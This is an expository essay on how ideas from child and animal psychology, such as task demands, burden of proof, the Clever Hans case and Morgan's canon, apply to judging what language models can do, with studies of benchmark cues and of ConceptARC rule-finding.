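# Task demands and the attribution of competence: what child and animal psychology offer to the evaluation of language models

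## Competence, performance and task demands

A student who gets a mathematics question wrong may not know the mathematics, or may know it but have misread the question because they are still learning English. The score alone doesn't show which. Psychologists who test young children and animals constantly face this problem, because their subjects cannot say what went wrong. Over more than a century of disputes, they have developed a vocabulary and some methods for dealing with it.

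The problem now arises for language models. A language model is a computer program that developers fit to a very large amount of text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word in a passage, and it can write an answer by choosing one word after another. Researchers give these programs exams and puzzles, including many meant for people, but neither a right nor a wrong answer by itself establishes what the program can do.

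In *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students*, Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2010) rewrote 25 multiple-choice mathematics questions with simpler sentences and more familiar words, and had experts check that the mathematics had stayed the same. They then randomly assigned seventh- and eighth-graders in California to answer either the original or the rewritten set. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US Education Department, reported the results in *WWC Review of the Report “Accommodations for English Language Learner Students”* (2012). Spanish-speaking English learners averaged 8.40 correct answers on the original wording and 9.16 on the simpler wording. Students already proficient in English averaged 15.59 on the original and 15.63 on the simpler wording.

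The simpler wording narrowed the gap between the two groups by about a tenth, from 7.19 points to 6.47, though this result is uncertain. The English learners' gain is statistically significant on its own, but when Sato and colleagues tested whether the benefit differed between groups, only one of their four scoring methods showed a significant difference, and it was not the plain count of correct answers. Language probably explains some of these students' wrong answers. The rest of the gap could come from mathematics they don't know or from language, since the rewritten questions were still in English.

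### Knowing a language and using it

The standard terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance as the use of language in concrete situations. Performance depends on competence, but memory, attention and slips of the tongue also affect it.

Chomsky's best-known illustration uses clauses nested inside one another. Any English speaker can easily follow *The nurse who the patient thanked went home*. Most readers get lost when a second clause is put inside the first: *The nurse who the patient who the doctor examined thanked went home.* The second sentence uses the same grammatical rule twice, and a reader with pencil and paper can see that it is grammatical by pairing each noun with its verb (the doctor examined, the patient thanked, the nurse went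 home). Readers who get lost know the grammar but run out of memory, because they have to hold three nouns at once before reaching the verbs.

Chomsky had a reason to blame memory rather than the grammar, besides preserving the claim that the speaker is competent. If memory is the limit, sentences should become hard when listeners have to hold unfinished material in mind, and other sentences of the same length should stay easy. This is roughly what happens. "This is the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" also stacks up clauses, but it is easy to follow because no noun has to be held in mind until its verb arrives much later. Memory limits don't explain every failure, however. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of an English speaker who understands nothing of a conversation in Mandarin. This person has no hidden knowledge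 of Mandarin that a better memory would let them use.

Psychologists have since extended both terms well beyond grammar. Competence now means whatever underlying ability or knowledge a test is meant to detect, and performance is what the subject does on a particular test, under that test's conditions. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define the terms without presupposing that the subject "knows" anything. They define competence as the capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how close the behaviour comes to that standard. These definitions are useful for machines, but whether a system counts as competent then depends largely on which conditions the evaluator considers ideal.

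### What counts as a task demand

A task demand is anything a test requires for success that is not part of the ability being tested, such as understanding the question, remembering several pieces of information or holding back a tempting response. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, point out that psychologists use the term without a precise definition. Millière and Rathkopf make it more precise by requiring that a task demand lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability being tested.

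Both conditions depend on who is taking the test and what it measures. The wording of the California questions is separate from mathematics for every student, but it lowers the scores of English learners and barely affects those of proficient students, so it is a task demand mainly for the English learners. In an English exam, the same wording would not be a task demand for anyone, because reading it would be the ability under test.

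Hu and Frank describe a test with fewer task demands as purer rather than easier, and they use arithmetic to explain the difference. Using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Putting the same small numbers into a story about marbles leaves the arithmetic unchanged, but the child must also read the story and work out which sum to do. Removing the story gives a score that depends more on arithmetic and less on reading.

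The California trial supports this fairly well. If the rewriting had made the mathematics easier, the proficient students should have improved too, but they did not, even though they got only about 15.6 of the 25 questions right and had plenty of room to improve. Sato and colleagues also calculated an index of how consistently the 25 questions measured a single thing, where higher is better. For the English learners, it rose from 0.61 with the original wording to 0.68 with the simpler wording, while for the proficient students it barely changed (0.79 and 0.78).

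A reduced-demand test removes some of the demands of the original test but measures the same ability. The demand gap is the difference between scores on the low-demand and high-demand versions. In California, the average gap was 0.76 of a point for English learners and 0.04 for proficient students.

Extra words do not always make a problem harder. Hu and Frank note that a story about familiar things can make a sum easier to grasp. A designer can also cut too much. If the aim is to find out whether children can turn a situation into a sum, the test needs the story about marbles, because a bare "7 + 5" does not measure that skill.

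### Four outcomes and two errors

A subject either has the ability or lacks it, and either passes the test or fails. (Abilities usually come in degrees, but the simple version is enough to show where the errors lie.)

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the ability** | The score is a fair guide | Something else in the test stopped the subject; risk of underattribution |
| **Lacks the ability** | The subject found another way to the answer; risk of overattribution | The score is a fair guide |

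Overattribution means crediting a subject with an ability it lacks (a false positive), and underattribution means denying it an ability it has (a false negative). Millière and Rathkopf illustrate them with one student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of nerves. The classic case of overattribution is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Psychologists who work with people routinely watch for both errors, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models watch almost exclusively for overattribution.

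The tester sees only whether the subject passed or failed, and has to change the test to find out which row of the table a failure belongs in. Firestone describes two cases where doing this gave different results. In one, babies drop their toys without seeming to care that they will fall, which might mean that they do not expect things to fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore tested infants without requiring them to use their hands. They showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. Firestone concludes that infants knew about gravity all along. That is a strong conclusion to draw from how long infants look, but the experiment did at least undermine the inference that babies drop toys because they do not know about gravity.

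The other case is that of chimpanzees, which do not learn to speak even when they grow up around English speakers. The shape of their vocal tract might be what prevents them, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but he never mastered the syntax signers use to build one clause into another. Because he failed even when he did not have to speak, it is safer to conclude that the ability is missing. The conclusion is still not certain, since Nim was one animal and somebody who believed in him could always suggest another obstacle. It is unclear whether that person would then have to show that the obstacle mattered, or the sceptic would have to show that it did not.

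### Who has to supply the evidence

That is a question about the burden of proof. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) defines the burden as a rational requirement to argue for your position or provide evidence for it. Where the burden is uneven, one conclusion stands by default, and anyone who wants to depart from it must provide the evidence.

Experimental science has a default of this kind in the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect or difference until the data show one. *Presumptive Reasoning and the Pragmatics of Assent* (1998) states that the higher the level of proof researchers require for an effect, the heavier the presumption that there is none. In a test of ability, the null hypothesis is usually that the subject is guessing. A child or an animal that scores no better than chance therefore tends to be recorded as lacking the ability,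 although the result shows only that nobody has yet demonstrated it. This convention reduces overattribution but increases underattribution.

A burden of proof determines who has to produce the next piece of evidence and how good it has to be. It differs from a starting guess, which is how probable someone thinks a claim is before seeing the results. A juror may think that most defendants are guilty but must still acquit when the prosecution has not made its case. Richard Whately insisted in 1828 that a presumption in favour of a view is not "a preponderance of probability" in its favour. Likewise, a psychologist can think it quite likely that chimpanzees know what others see and still hold that anyone who asserts it in print should support it with an experiment. The guess moves a little with every result, and a failure should move it further when the test made few other demands.

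Dare and Kingsbury argue that it is fair to put a heavier burden of proof on one side mainly when something matters more than getting at the truth. Criminal courts, for example, would rather free the guilty than jail the innocent. Similarly, a handyman offered somebody else's ladder should want evidence that it is safe before climbing it, but needs no evidence to stay on the ground. In an inquiry whose only aim is to find out what is true, they argue, both sides normally have an equal duty to provide evidence.

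Dare and Kingsbury use the stomach ulcer as their example of what goes wrong otherwise. In the early 1980s doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. From 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported evidence for a bacterium, and the Australian Gastroenterology Society turned down Marshall's report for its annual meeting, one of only eight rejections among 67 submissions. In 1988 the two ran a double-blind trial of antibiotics against the usual treatment, and the results clearly supported the bacterial theory. The US National Institutes of Health accepted antibiotics as the default therapy in 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think the profession had put too heavy a burden of proof on the new theory, though they grant that there was some case for caution because the old treatment was safe and worked reasonably well. They argue that new theories generally appear to carry a heavier burden only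 because supporters of the established view have usually met the same burden already.

If that is right, a psychologist who says that three-year-olds lack some ability owes as much evidence as one who says they have it. In practice, though, one side has to produce the next piece of evidence. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, separate two obligations that are both called the burden of proof. One is to have sufficient evidence for what you believe, and where truth is the only aim, it applies equally to everyone and never shifts. The other is to put evidence forward at a given stage of an argument, and it can fall more heavily on one side and shift between them. Before anyone tried sign language, it was reasonable to ask those who denied that chimpanzees were capable of language how they had ruled out the vocal tract as the obstacle.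 After Nim, it seems reasonable to ask the other side for the next experiment.

Without such a rule the argument need never end, because a determined defender can blame almost any failure on the test. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen came close to making this a principle. During the 1970s psychologists had found that adults make systematic mistakes in reasoning about probability. In *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?* (1981), Cohen argued that no experiment could show that ordinary people's underlying competence in reasoning was at fault. But if no result can count against a competence, crediting people with it tells us little about what they will do.

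A determined sceptic can also explain away success. Suppose a student answers every addition question correctly. The student may have memorised the answers, which would not be competence at addition, as Millière and Rathkopf say of a machine with a giant table of stored sums. If the examiner sets new sums and the student gets those right too, the sceptic can suggest a cleverer trick, and then another. But a trick that gives the right answer to any sum is hard to tell apart from knowing how to add.

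Test demands sometimes cause failures and tricks sometimes produce successes, so neither explanation can be banned, but each should be specific enough to be proved wrong. Someone who blames a failure on the test should name the demand responsible and predict whose scores will rise when it is removed. Sato and colleagues, for example, could predict higher scores for English learners but not for proficient students. Someone who suspects that a success came from a trick should name the trick and predict that the success will disappear once the tester has made the trick impossible.

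## Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans to visitors free of charge in a Berlin courtyard every day at about noon. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot or moving his head. When someone asked him to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He gave the factors of 28, told the time from a watch, spelled words with a numbered table of letters and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced teachers put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

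The main record of the case is Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), a translation of a German book published in 1907. Pfungst ran the experiments that solved the case, and Carl Stumpf, a professor at the University of Berlin, led the investigation and wrote the book's introduction. The experiments on the horse ended in November 1904, though later accounts often date the investigation to 1907.

Von Osten had taught Hans for about four years, much as he might have taught a child. He used a counting frame, rewarded right answers with bread or carrots, and never used a whip. He seems to have been sincere. When Hans failed an important test, von Osten became furious with the horse, but the next day he believed in its intelligence as firmly as ever.

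### The commission of September 1904

Many people suspected a trick. But in July 1904 a zoologist named Schillings, who had come as a sceptic, found that Hans answered him even when von Osten was away. This ruled out an ordinary trick unless Schillings was in on it. The newspapers argued about it for months, and Stumpf proposed a commission.

A commission of thirteen men, one of them a circus manager, reported on 12 September. They had asked only whether the questioners were helping the horse on purpose, and they found no sign of it. They said they could also rule out unintentional signals of the kinds then known. Stumpf later explained that the circus manager would have noticed any signal that trainers normally use, whether or not the questioner meant to give it. The commission took no position on whether Hans could think and recommended further research.

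Much of the public nevertheless took the report to mean that Hans could think, overlooking the possibility that an honest questioner could give the answer away without knowing it. Stumpf had considered this, but he expected the cue to be something like a faint whisper through the nose. He couldn't believe that a horse would see a movement that a circus manager had missed.

### When the questioner did not know the answer

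From 13 October to 29 November, Stumpf, Pfungst and a colleague, von Hornbostel, tested Hans about four times a week, mostly in a tent in von Osten's courtyard. Pfungst began with the simplest test of whether Hans worked out the answers himself, asking questions to which nobody present knew the answer. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. The experimenters then repeated the question with the answer known.

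| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 correct | 8% of 49 correct |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on the frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst mixed trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not, so tiredness or sulking could not explain the difference in Hans's accuracy. In one series with number cards, von Osten asked the questions. Hans tapped 14 for a card showing 8 that von Osten had not seen, then tapped 8 after von Osten had seen it. Hans also got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew the answers to exactly those four.

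### When the horse could not see the questioner

Hans was therefore getting help from somebody. Von Osten thought Hans's ears were so keen that he could hear a question someone asked only in their mind. Pfungst found that he didn't have to ask the question at all, even silently, so the help had to come later, while Hans was tapping.

He tested sight first, using blinders 15 centimetres square. The questioner stood beside Hans, who strained so hard to look round that Pfungst could not always tell whether he had succeeded. Pfungst therefore sorted the 102 trials into three groups. Hans got 89 per cent right in the 56 trials in which he saw the questioner, 6 per cent (two answers) in the 35 in which he did not, and 18 per cent in the 11 doubtful ones. Since he wore the blinders throughout, discomfort could not explain the failures. (These figures have since become confused with those for known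 and unknown answers, for example in Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*.)

The third group mattered because von Osten counted doubtful trials as trials in which Hans could not see. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, 39 of 108 trials were doubtful, and Hans got 72 per cent of those right. On von Osten's count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing anyone. Some observers concluded that he did not need to see, and a newspaper reported that he still answered correctly in blinders.

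### How Hans knew when to stop

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. The questioners counted along, growing tenser as the right number approached. When it came, they relaxed and their heads jerked up very slightly, and Hans drew his foot back. None of the questioners knew they were doing this, and at first Pfungst did it himself without noticing.

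The questioners may have been reacting to the horse. To find out, one observer timed the questioner's head movements with a stopwatch while another timed the movements of the horse's foot. When Schillings or Pfungst asked the questions, the head moved first in 74 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the series. The results for von Osten were much less clear, because his movements were the smallest and he fidgeted.

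By making the movements deliberately, Pfungst confirmed that they controlled Hans's tapping. Whenever he bent forward, Hans began to tap, even if nobody had asked a question. Lowering only his head was enough in 29 of 30 trials. If he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. When asked for 3 plus 4, Hans tapped 14 if Pfungst stayed bent until the 14th tap. Twenty-six trials of this sort gave similar results.

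The same signals explained details that had impressed visitors. Hans tapped faster for large numbers because questioners leaned further forward when they expected a long answer, which made him seem to know that he had a long way to go. He was often wrong by exactly one because the questioner's head moved a moment too early or too late, and these errors looked like slips in counting.

Pfungst then took the horse's place. At the Psychological Institute in Berlin, he had 25 people, some only five or six years old, stand beside him and think hard of a number while he tapped with his hand. He stopped when he saw what he took to be the signal. All but two made the movement, usually over less than a millimetre, and with practice Pfungst could tap out numbers as high as 96. He could sometimes tell whether a person had thought of 3 + 2 or 2 + 3, from a smaller jerk after the first number. His own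 ability to do arithmetic could not help him guess a number in somebody else's head, so the movement alone was enough for him to tap the right answer.

In a second set of trials, 12 people each thought of an idea from a set of four or six, such as "up", "left" or "no". Pfungst used small movements of their heads and eyes to name the right idea in 73 per cent of 350 trials, compared with at most 25 per cent expected from guessing. This showed that people other than von Osten gave such signals, and that they also did so when thinking of things other than numbers.

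### No evidence of arithmetic, but evidence of another skill

Pfungst concluded that Hans could not read, count or calculate. His experiments support a slightly weaker claim, that nobody had evidence that Hans could. When the questioner did not know the answer, he still leaned forward and moved his head at some point, and Hans still followed these movements. A horse that could count a little, but had learned to trust the person beside it, would have failed in the same way. Hans also had little reason to learn to count if he could earn the carrot by watching people. The experiments provide even less evidence about other horses, since no other horse took part.

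Von Osten's evidence was Hans's right answers, and Pfungst had explained those without arithmetic, so anyone who still believed in the arithmetic needed new evidence. Von Osten's supporters explained the failures by saying that Hans lost respect for questioners who he could tell did not know the answer. In the terms of this report, they were blaming a task demand. Their explanation predicts failure when the questioner does not know the answer, but it does not predict that Hans will tap 20 for a questioner who knows he asked for 13.

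The experiments also revealed a real skill that people had overlooked while crediting Hans with arithmetic, for which there was no good evidence. Hans responded accurately, from up to three and a half metres away, to movements that a circus manager and thousands of spectators had missed, even though experts of the time thought that horses had poor sight.

Before Pfungst, one sceptic blamed von Osten's hat, another blamed the hand that went into his carrot pocket, and others suggested smell or rays from the brain. Some alleged fraud without having watched the horse properly. None of this persuaded believers, and it should not have, since Schillings usually worked bareheaded and Pfungst later found that hand movements had no effect. Pfungst succeeded because he named a particular movement and showed that Hans's answers followed it even when it led to the wrong number. He did not rely on a general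 preference for simpler explanations, such as Morgan's canon.

### Word cues in benchmark questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to score and compare AI models. If the wording of the questions happens to give away the answers, a model could score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to test. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) looked for such cues in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks on subjects such as law, moral judgement and spatial reasoning.

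For each benchmark they fitted a simple statistical formula to some of the questions and tested it on others. The formula used only surface features, such as which words and pairs of words appeared and how readable the text was. It could not reason about law or space, so if it did well, the questions contained usable cues. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

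A kappa of 0 means accuracy no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect accuracy. If guessing gets 50 per cent right, getting 80 per cent right gives a kappa of 0.6. The formula scored above 0.2, the usual threshold for a small but detectable effect, on 9 of the 19 benchmarks. It scored above 0.6 on two of them, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial inference.

This is like discovering that questioners jerk their heads without knowing whether the horse is watching. To see whether language models used the cues, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared 44 models' scores on questions that the formula got right with their scores on questions that it got wrong. Models from four of the 11 developers (OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer) tended to do better on the predictable questions. The evidence was moderate at best, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1 after correction for multiple tests,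 and the predictable questions may also have been easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their findings inconclusive and say that settling the matter would require experiments that manipulate the questions.

Niven and Kao had already done this in 2019 with BERT, an early language model. BERT did well on a test of arguments partly by picking up on words such as "not". In a test much closer to what Pfungst did, Niven and Kao rewrote the questions to break the link between those words and the right answers, and BERT's accuracy fell badly.

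### Right grids and wrong rules

Another way to look for shortcuts is to ask the model for its reasoning as well as its answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The designers built each puzzle around a simple idea, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

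Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all since overtaken by stronger models. The researchers asked for the finished grid and the rule in words, and compared each rule with the one the designers had intended. In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. The models received the grid as text, with a number standing for each colour. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and produced the right grid, but it did not use the colour's position in the row.

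When the models were given text input and allowed to run code, o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right, slightly more than the 73 per cent people got in an earlier study. But o3 gave the intended rule for only 72.7 per cent of its correct grids, compared with 72.4 per cent for Gemini, 80.3 per cent for Claude and 91.1 per cent for people.

The human figure leaves out the roughly 19 per cent of rules that were missing or too unclear to judge. If nobody had the intended rule in mind in those cases, the figure drops to 74 per cent, about the same as for o3 and Gemini. That is unlikely, but it makes the size of the gap between people and models uncertain. The people also saw pictures, while the models saw numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given numbers might have taken the same shortcuts, which nobody has tested.

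The rule a model states may also not be how it found the answer, although in over 90 per cent of cases the rule matched the grid the model produced, whether or not the grid was right. Not every unintended rule is a trick. For one "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini's rule depended on whether an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a substitute for the real idea, but it is fairly close to what "outside" means.

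They came closer to Pfungst's method in a preliminary test of a later model, GPT-5.2, on the original ARC puzzles that inspired ConceptARC. They replaced the numbers representing colours with symbols such as ! and &, which should make no difference to anyone reasoning about shapes. Over two runs, accuracy fell from 77 and 81 per cent to 63 and 67 per cent. They concluded that the model had become too closely fitted to the numbers. However, unfamiliar symbols might also make a grid harder to read, which would be a task demand. Either way, the model kept most of its accuracy, whereas Hans's accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 8 when his questioner did not know the number on the card.

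A rule that works by coincidence should eventually fail as new grids are added. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 new puzzles with the help of a computer program and set ten test grids for each. They tested only models that are free to download, and the best got 63 per cent of the grids right. But every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. This suggests that many correct grids did not come from a reliable grasp of the rule, though ten out of ten is a harsh standard. A solver who knows the rule but slips on one grid in ten, on average, would meet it only about a third of the time.

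When Beger and colleagues showed the puzzles as images, they found many cases of a right rule with a wrong grid:

| Model | Correct grid | Intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. Counting only correct grids would therefore underestimate how often they had found the rule, although it overestimated this when they worked from text.

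## Morgan's canon: preferring the lower explanation

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), published ten years before Pfungst tested Clever Hans, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out a rule for explaining what animals do. He wrote that a psychologist may not attribute an action to "a higher psychical faculty" if it could come from "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". The rule soon became known as Morgan's canon. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, still learn it as students, but they have never agreed on what it requires.

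Morgan's dog shows what Morgan meant by higher and lower faculties. As Halina recounts in *Morgan's Canon* (2026), the dog first lifted a gate latch with his head by accident, and eventually he learned to repeat the movement that had let him out. Psychologists call this associative learning. The animal connects an action with its result and need not understand why one leads to the other. Anyone who saw the dog open the gate might think he understood how latches work, which would take reasoning, a higher faculty than associative learning.

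The dog's history shows that associative learning was enough to explain the trick. It doesn't rule out that he came to understand the latch, because a dog that understood it would lift it the same way.

A lower faculty can still be a mental one. Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, describes a dispute between Morgan and the naturalist George Romanes, who thought dogs had a general idea of "good for eating", separate from any particular food. Morgan replied that dogs only needed to recognise particular things as good to eat. He admitted that even this was a concept in some sense, but he doubted that a dog could think about the quality without thinking of some food that had it.

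Readers misunderstood the canon almost at once, so Morgan added a qualification in 1903. He wrote that the canon "by no means excludes" a higher explanation if "we already have independent evidence" of higher processes in the same animal. *The Modern Role of Morgan’s Canon in Comparative Psychology* (Karin-D’Arcy, 2005) gives the example of gaze following. Experiments show that chimpanzees follow a person's gaze, so a researcher may assume that they also follow each other's. But the researcher cannot conclude that chimpanzees understand what seeing is merely because humans follow gazes and understand it, since that evidence comes from a different species.

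### Simplicity, anthropomorphism and evolution

Many psychologists treat the canon as a rule of parsimony, which means preferring the simplest explanation when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, reports that 18 of 32 history of psychology textbooks published between 1991 and 2005 presented it this way. But Morgan rejected this idea on the page after the canon, writing that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He thought the canon would often favour the more complicated explanation. For example, supposing that a dog opens a gate for the same reason a person does is simpler than tracing a history of accidents and rewards.

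Others treat the canon as a guard against anthropomorphism. The behaviourists, who wanted to explain behaviour without mentioning minds, went furthest. B. F. Skinner wrote in 1938 that Morgan had explained animal behaviour without mental states. But Morgan's method depended on comparing animals with humans. He believed that the human mind is the only one we know at first hand, so a psychologist had to look inward, work out which processes lay behind a human action, and then decide which of them an animal shared. Morgan may well have wanted people to read less into animals, but he can't have meant to ban the comparison.

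Morgan based his canon on evolution. He thought that higher faculties evolved from lower ones, so an animal may have the lower ones without the higher. We should therefore not assume that it has a higher faculty until we have good reason to. This reading fits his text best, but his "psychological scale" is outdated. Evolution is a branching tree, not a ladder with humans at the top, so some psychologists have redefined the scale. According to *Interpretations without justification* (Mercado, 2016), Sara Shettleworth counts a process as lower if many species have it, and as higher if it is a recent speciality of a few.

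### Assuming the lower process, or staying undecided

In 1997 J. David Smith and colleagues trained people and two rhesus monkeys to judge whether a display was dense or sparse. The subjects could also choose an escape response, which spared them the penalty for a wrong answer. The monkeys escaped in the same pattern as the people, who said afterwards that they had escaped when they were unsure. Perhaps the monkeys also knew that they were unsure, which would be metacognition, or awareness of one's own mental states. Or perhaps they had simply learned that escaping was the best response to a display of medium density.

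While both explanations fit, a psychologist who follows the strong reading of the canon should conclude that the monkeys lack metacognition, at least until someone produces better evidence. The weak reading only rules out concluding that they have it, so the psychologist may leave the question open. Fitzpatrick distinguishes the two readings in *Against Morgan's Canon* and points out that Morgan himself used the canon in both ways. As an example of the strong reading, Fitzpatrick cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who reviewed experiments on animal metacognition in 2008, found that lower processes could account for the results, and inferred that the ability was absent.

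Fitzpatrick has argued since 2008 that psychologists should drop the canon altogether. He would replace it with a principle he calls Evidentialism, under which nobody should accept an explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence favours it over its rivals. The three positions place the burden of proof differently:

| Rule | Conclusion while both explanations fit | Who has to supply evidence |
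|---|---|---|
| Strong canon | The monkeys lack metacognition | Anyone who says they have it |
| Weak canon | Undecided | Anyone who says they have it; the rule sets no standard for denying it |
| Evidentialism | Undecided | Anyone who says they have it or that they lack it |

Under the strong canon, a sceptic can win the argument without an experiment, just by thinking of a lower explanation. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism". Under the weak canon, a lower explanation only prevents the other side from claiming success.

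Mercado worries that following the evidence seldom decides anything, because most experiments fit several accounts of what the animal represents or understands. That is true of the monkey experiments, but if the evidence is balanced, "undecided" is the right thing to report. Researchers still have to choose their next experiment, and trying to rule out associative learning is often sensible. They can use a lower explanation in this way without believing it. Voudouris (2026), in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, argues that simplicity also helps researchers think of new hypotheses, which is different from deciding which hypothesis is true.

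### Reasons for favouring the lower explanation

The usual argument for the canon is that people are too ready to see human-like minds in animals. Karin-D'Arcy suggests that humans evolved to interpret behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires because it helped them predict one another. They do this automatically, and it can be useful even when they get the cause of the behaviour wrong. For example, an observer who sees a driver move off when the light turns green cannot tell whether the driver understands that the cross traffic has stopped or has merely learned that other drivers honk at anyone who waits.

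She applies the same caution to people in the monkey experiment. Smith had complained that it made no sense to explain identical results by metacognition in humans and by association in monkeys. Karin-D'Arcy agrees, but suggests that the humans may also have responded by association and only afterwards described this as being unsure. This is a fair answer to the charge that the canon uses a double standard, but it means doubting what people report about their own minds.

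A tendency to overattribute is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but not to assume the opposite. Fitzpatrick points out that staying neutral would also correct for the tendency, whereas the strong canon makes underattribution more likely. Frans de Waal calls one form of that error "anthropodenial". Karin-D'Arcy also credits the canon with making researchers more careful and their tests more valid, but Mercado notes that there is no evidence for this.

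Simplicity is no more help, because an explanation can be simple in one way and complicated in another. The philosopher Elliott Sober showed in 2005 that counting mental processes and counting evolutionary changes can favour opposite conclusions. Suppose, for illustration, that people and chimpanzees can both pick the right tool for an unfamiliar job and that monkeys cannot. All three learn by association, and people also understand cause and effect. There are at least two ways to explain the chimpanzees' success:

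| Explanation | Processes in chimpanzees | Evolutionary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees understand cause and effect, as people do | Two: association and causal understanding | One: causal understanding evolved in a shared ancestor |
| Chimpanzees have an improved form of associative learning | One: association | Two: the improvement in chimpanzees, and causal understanding in humans |

Someone who wants the fewest processes will choose the second explanation, and someone who wants the fewest evolutionary changes will choose the first.

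Evolutionary parsimony doesn't automatically favour the higher explanation either, because the number of changes each explanation requires depends on the details. If ordinary associative learning is enough for the chimpanzees, it didn't need to improve, and the only change is the arrival of causal understanding in humans. The two explanations then tie at one change each, though the monkeys' failure would still need explaining. Daniel Povinelli and colleagues have proposed a similar history for social behaviour, in which apes and humans share an old system for predicting what others will do, and humans later added a second system that interprets behaviour in terms of intentions.

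Fitzpatrick notes that an associative explanation may need more assumptions about the animal's past experience. A psychologist who appeals to simplicity therefore has to explain why positing fewer or less sophisticated processes should matter more than other kinds of simplicity, such as making fewer assumptions.

A better argument is that lower processes are more common in nature, so any given animal is more likely to be using one. In terms of probability:

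odds of the higher explanation after a result = odds before × (probability of the result if the higher explanation is true / probability of the result if the lower one is true)

If both explanations predict the monkeys' behaviour equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A psychologist who put the odds at one to three before the experiment should leave them there afterwards. Any preference for the lower explanation has to come from what was known beforehand.

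Sometimes that knowledge is good. Fitzpatrick accepts, for example, that metacognition is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's tiny brain. Our knowledge of other animals is much weaker. Researchers have only begun to study metacognition in animals, so they don't know how rare it is, and even if it is rare, humans' close relatives are among the animals most likely to have it. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has also disputed how much association explains, arguing that even standard conditioning experiments, the traditional examples of associative learning, need richer explanations.

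Halina suggests using the canon only where this kind of background evidence exists. Nearly all vertebrates learn by association, and so do some invertebrates, such as honeybees and cuttlefish. If researchers know that a species can learn this way, they should rule out associative learning before crediting the animal with something more sophisticated. Cecilia Heyes takes a similar position in *Simple minds* (2012). She argues that researchers should always consider associative learning as an explanation, since it is so widespread and shapes so much human behaviour, but she doesn't think they should accept it by default.

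Philosophers have generally thought that Morgan's evolutionary argument was fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, although they say that defending the canon is not their main aim. In their reading, the argument assumes that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. Applied to the dog, the argument would be roughly that any dog able to understand latches could also learn by association, and that if association already lets dogs open gates, understanding latches would not help them further in opening them. The fact that a dog opens gates would therefore be no reason to think that dogs evolved the understanding.

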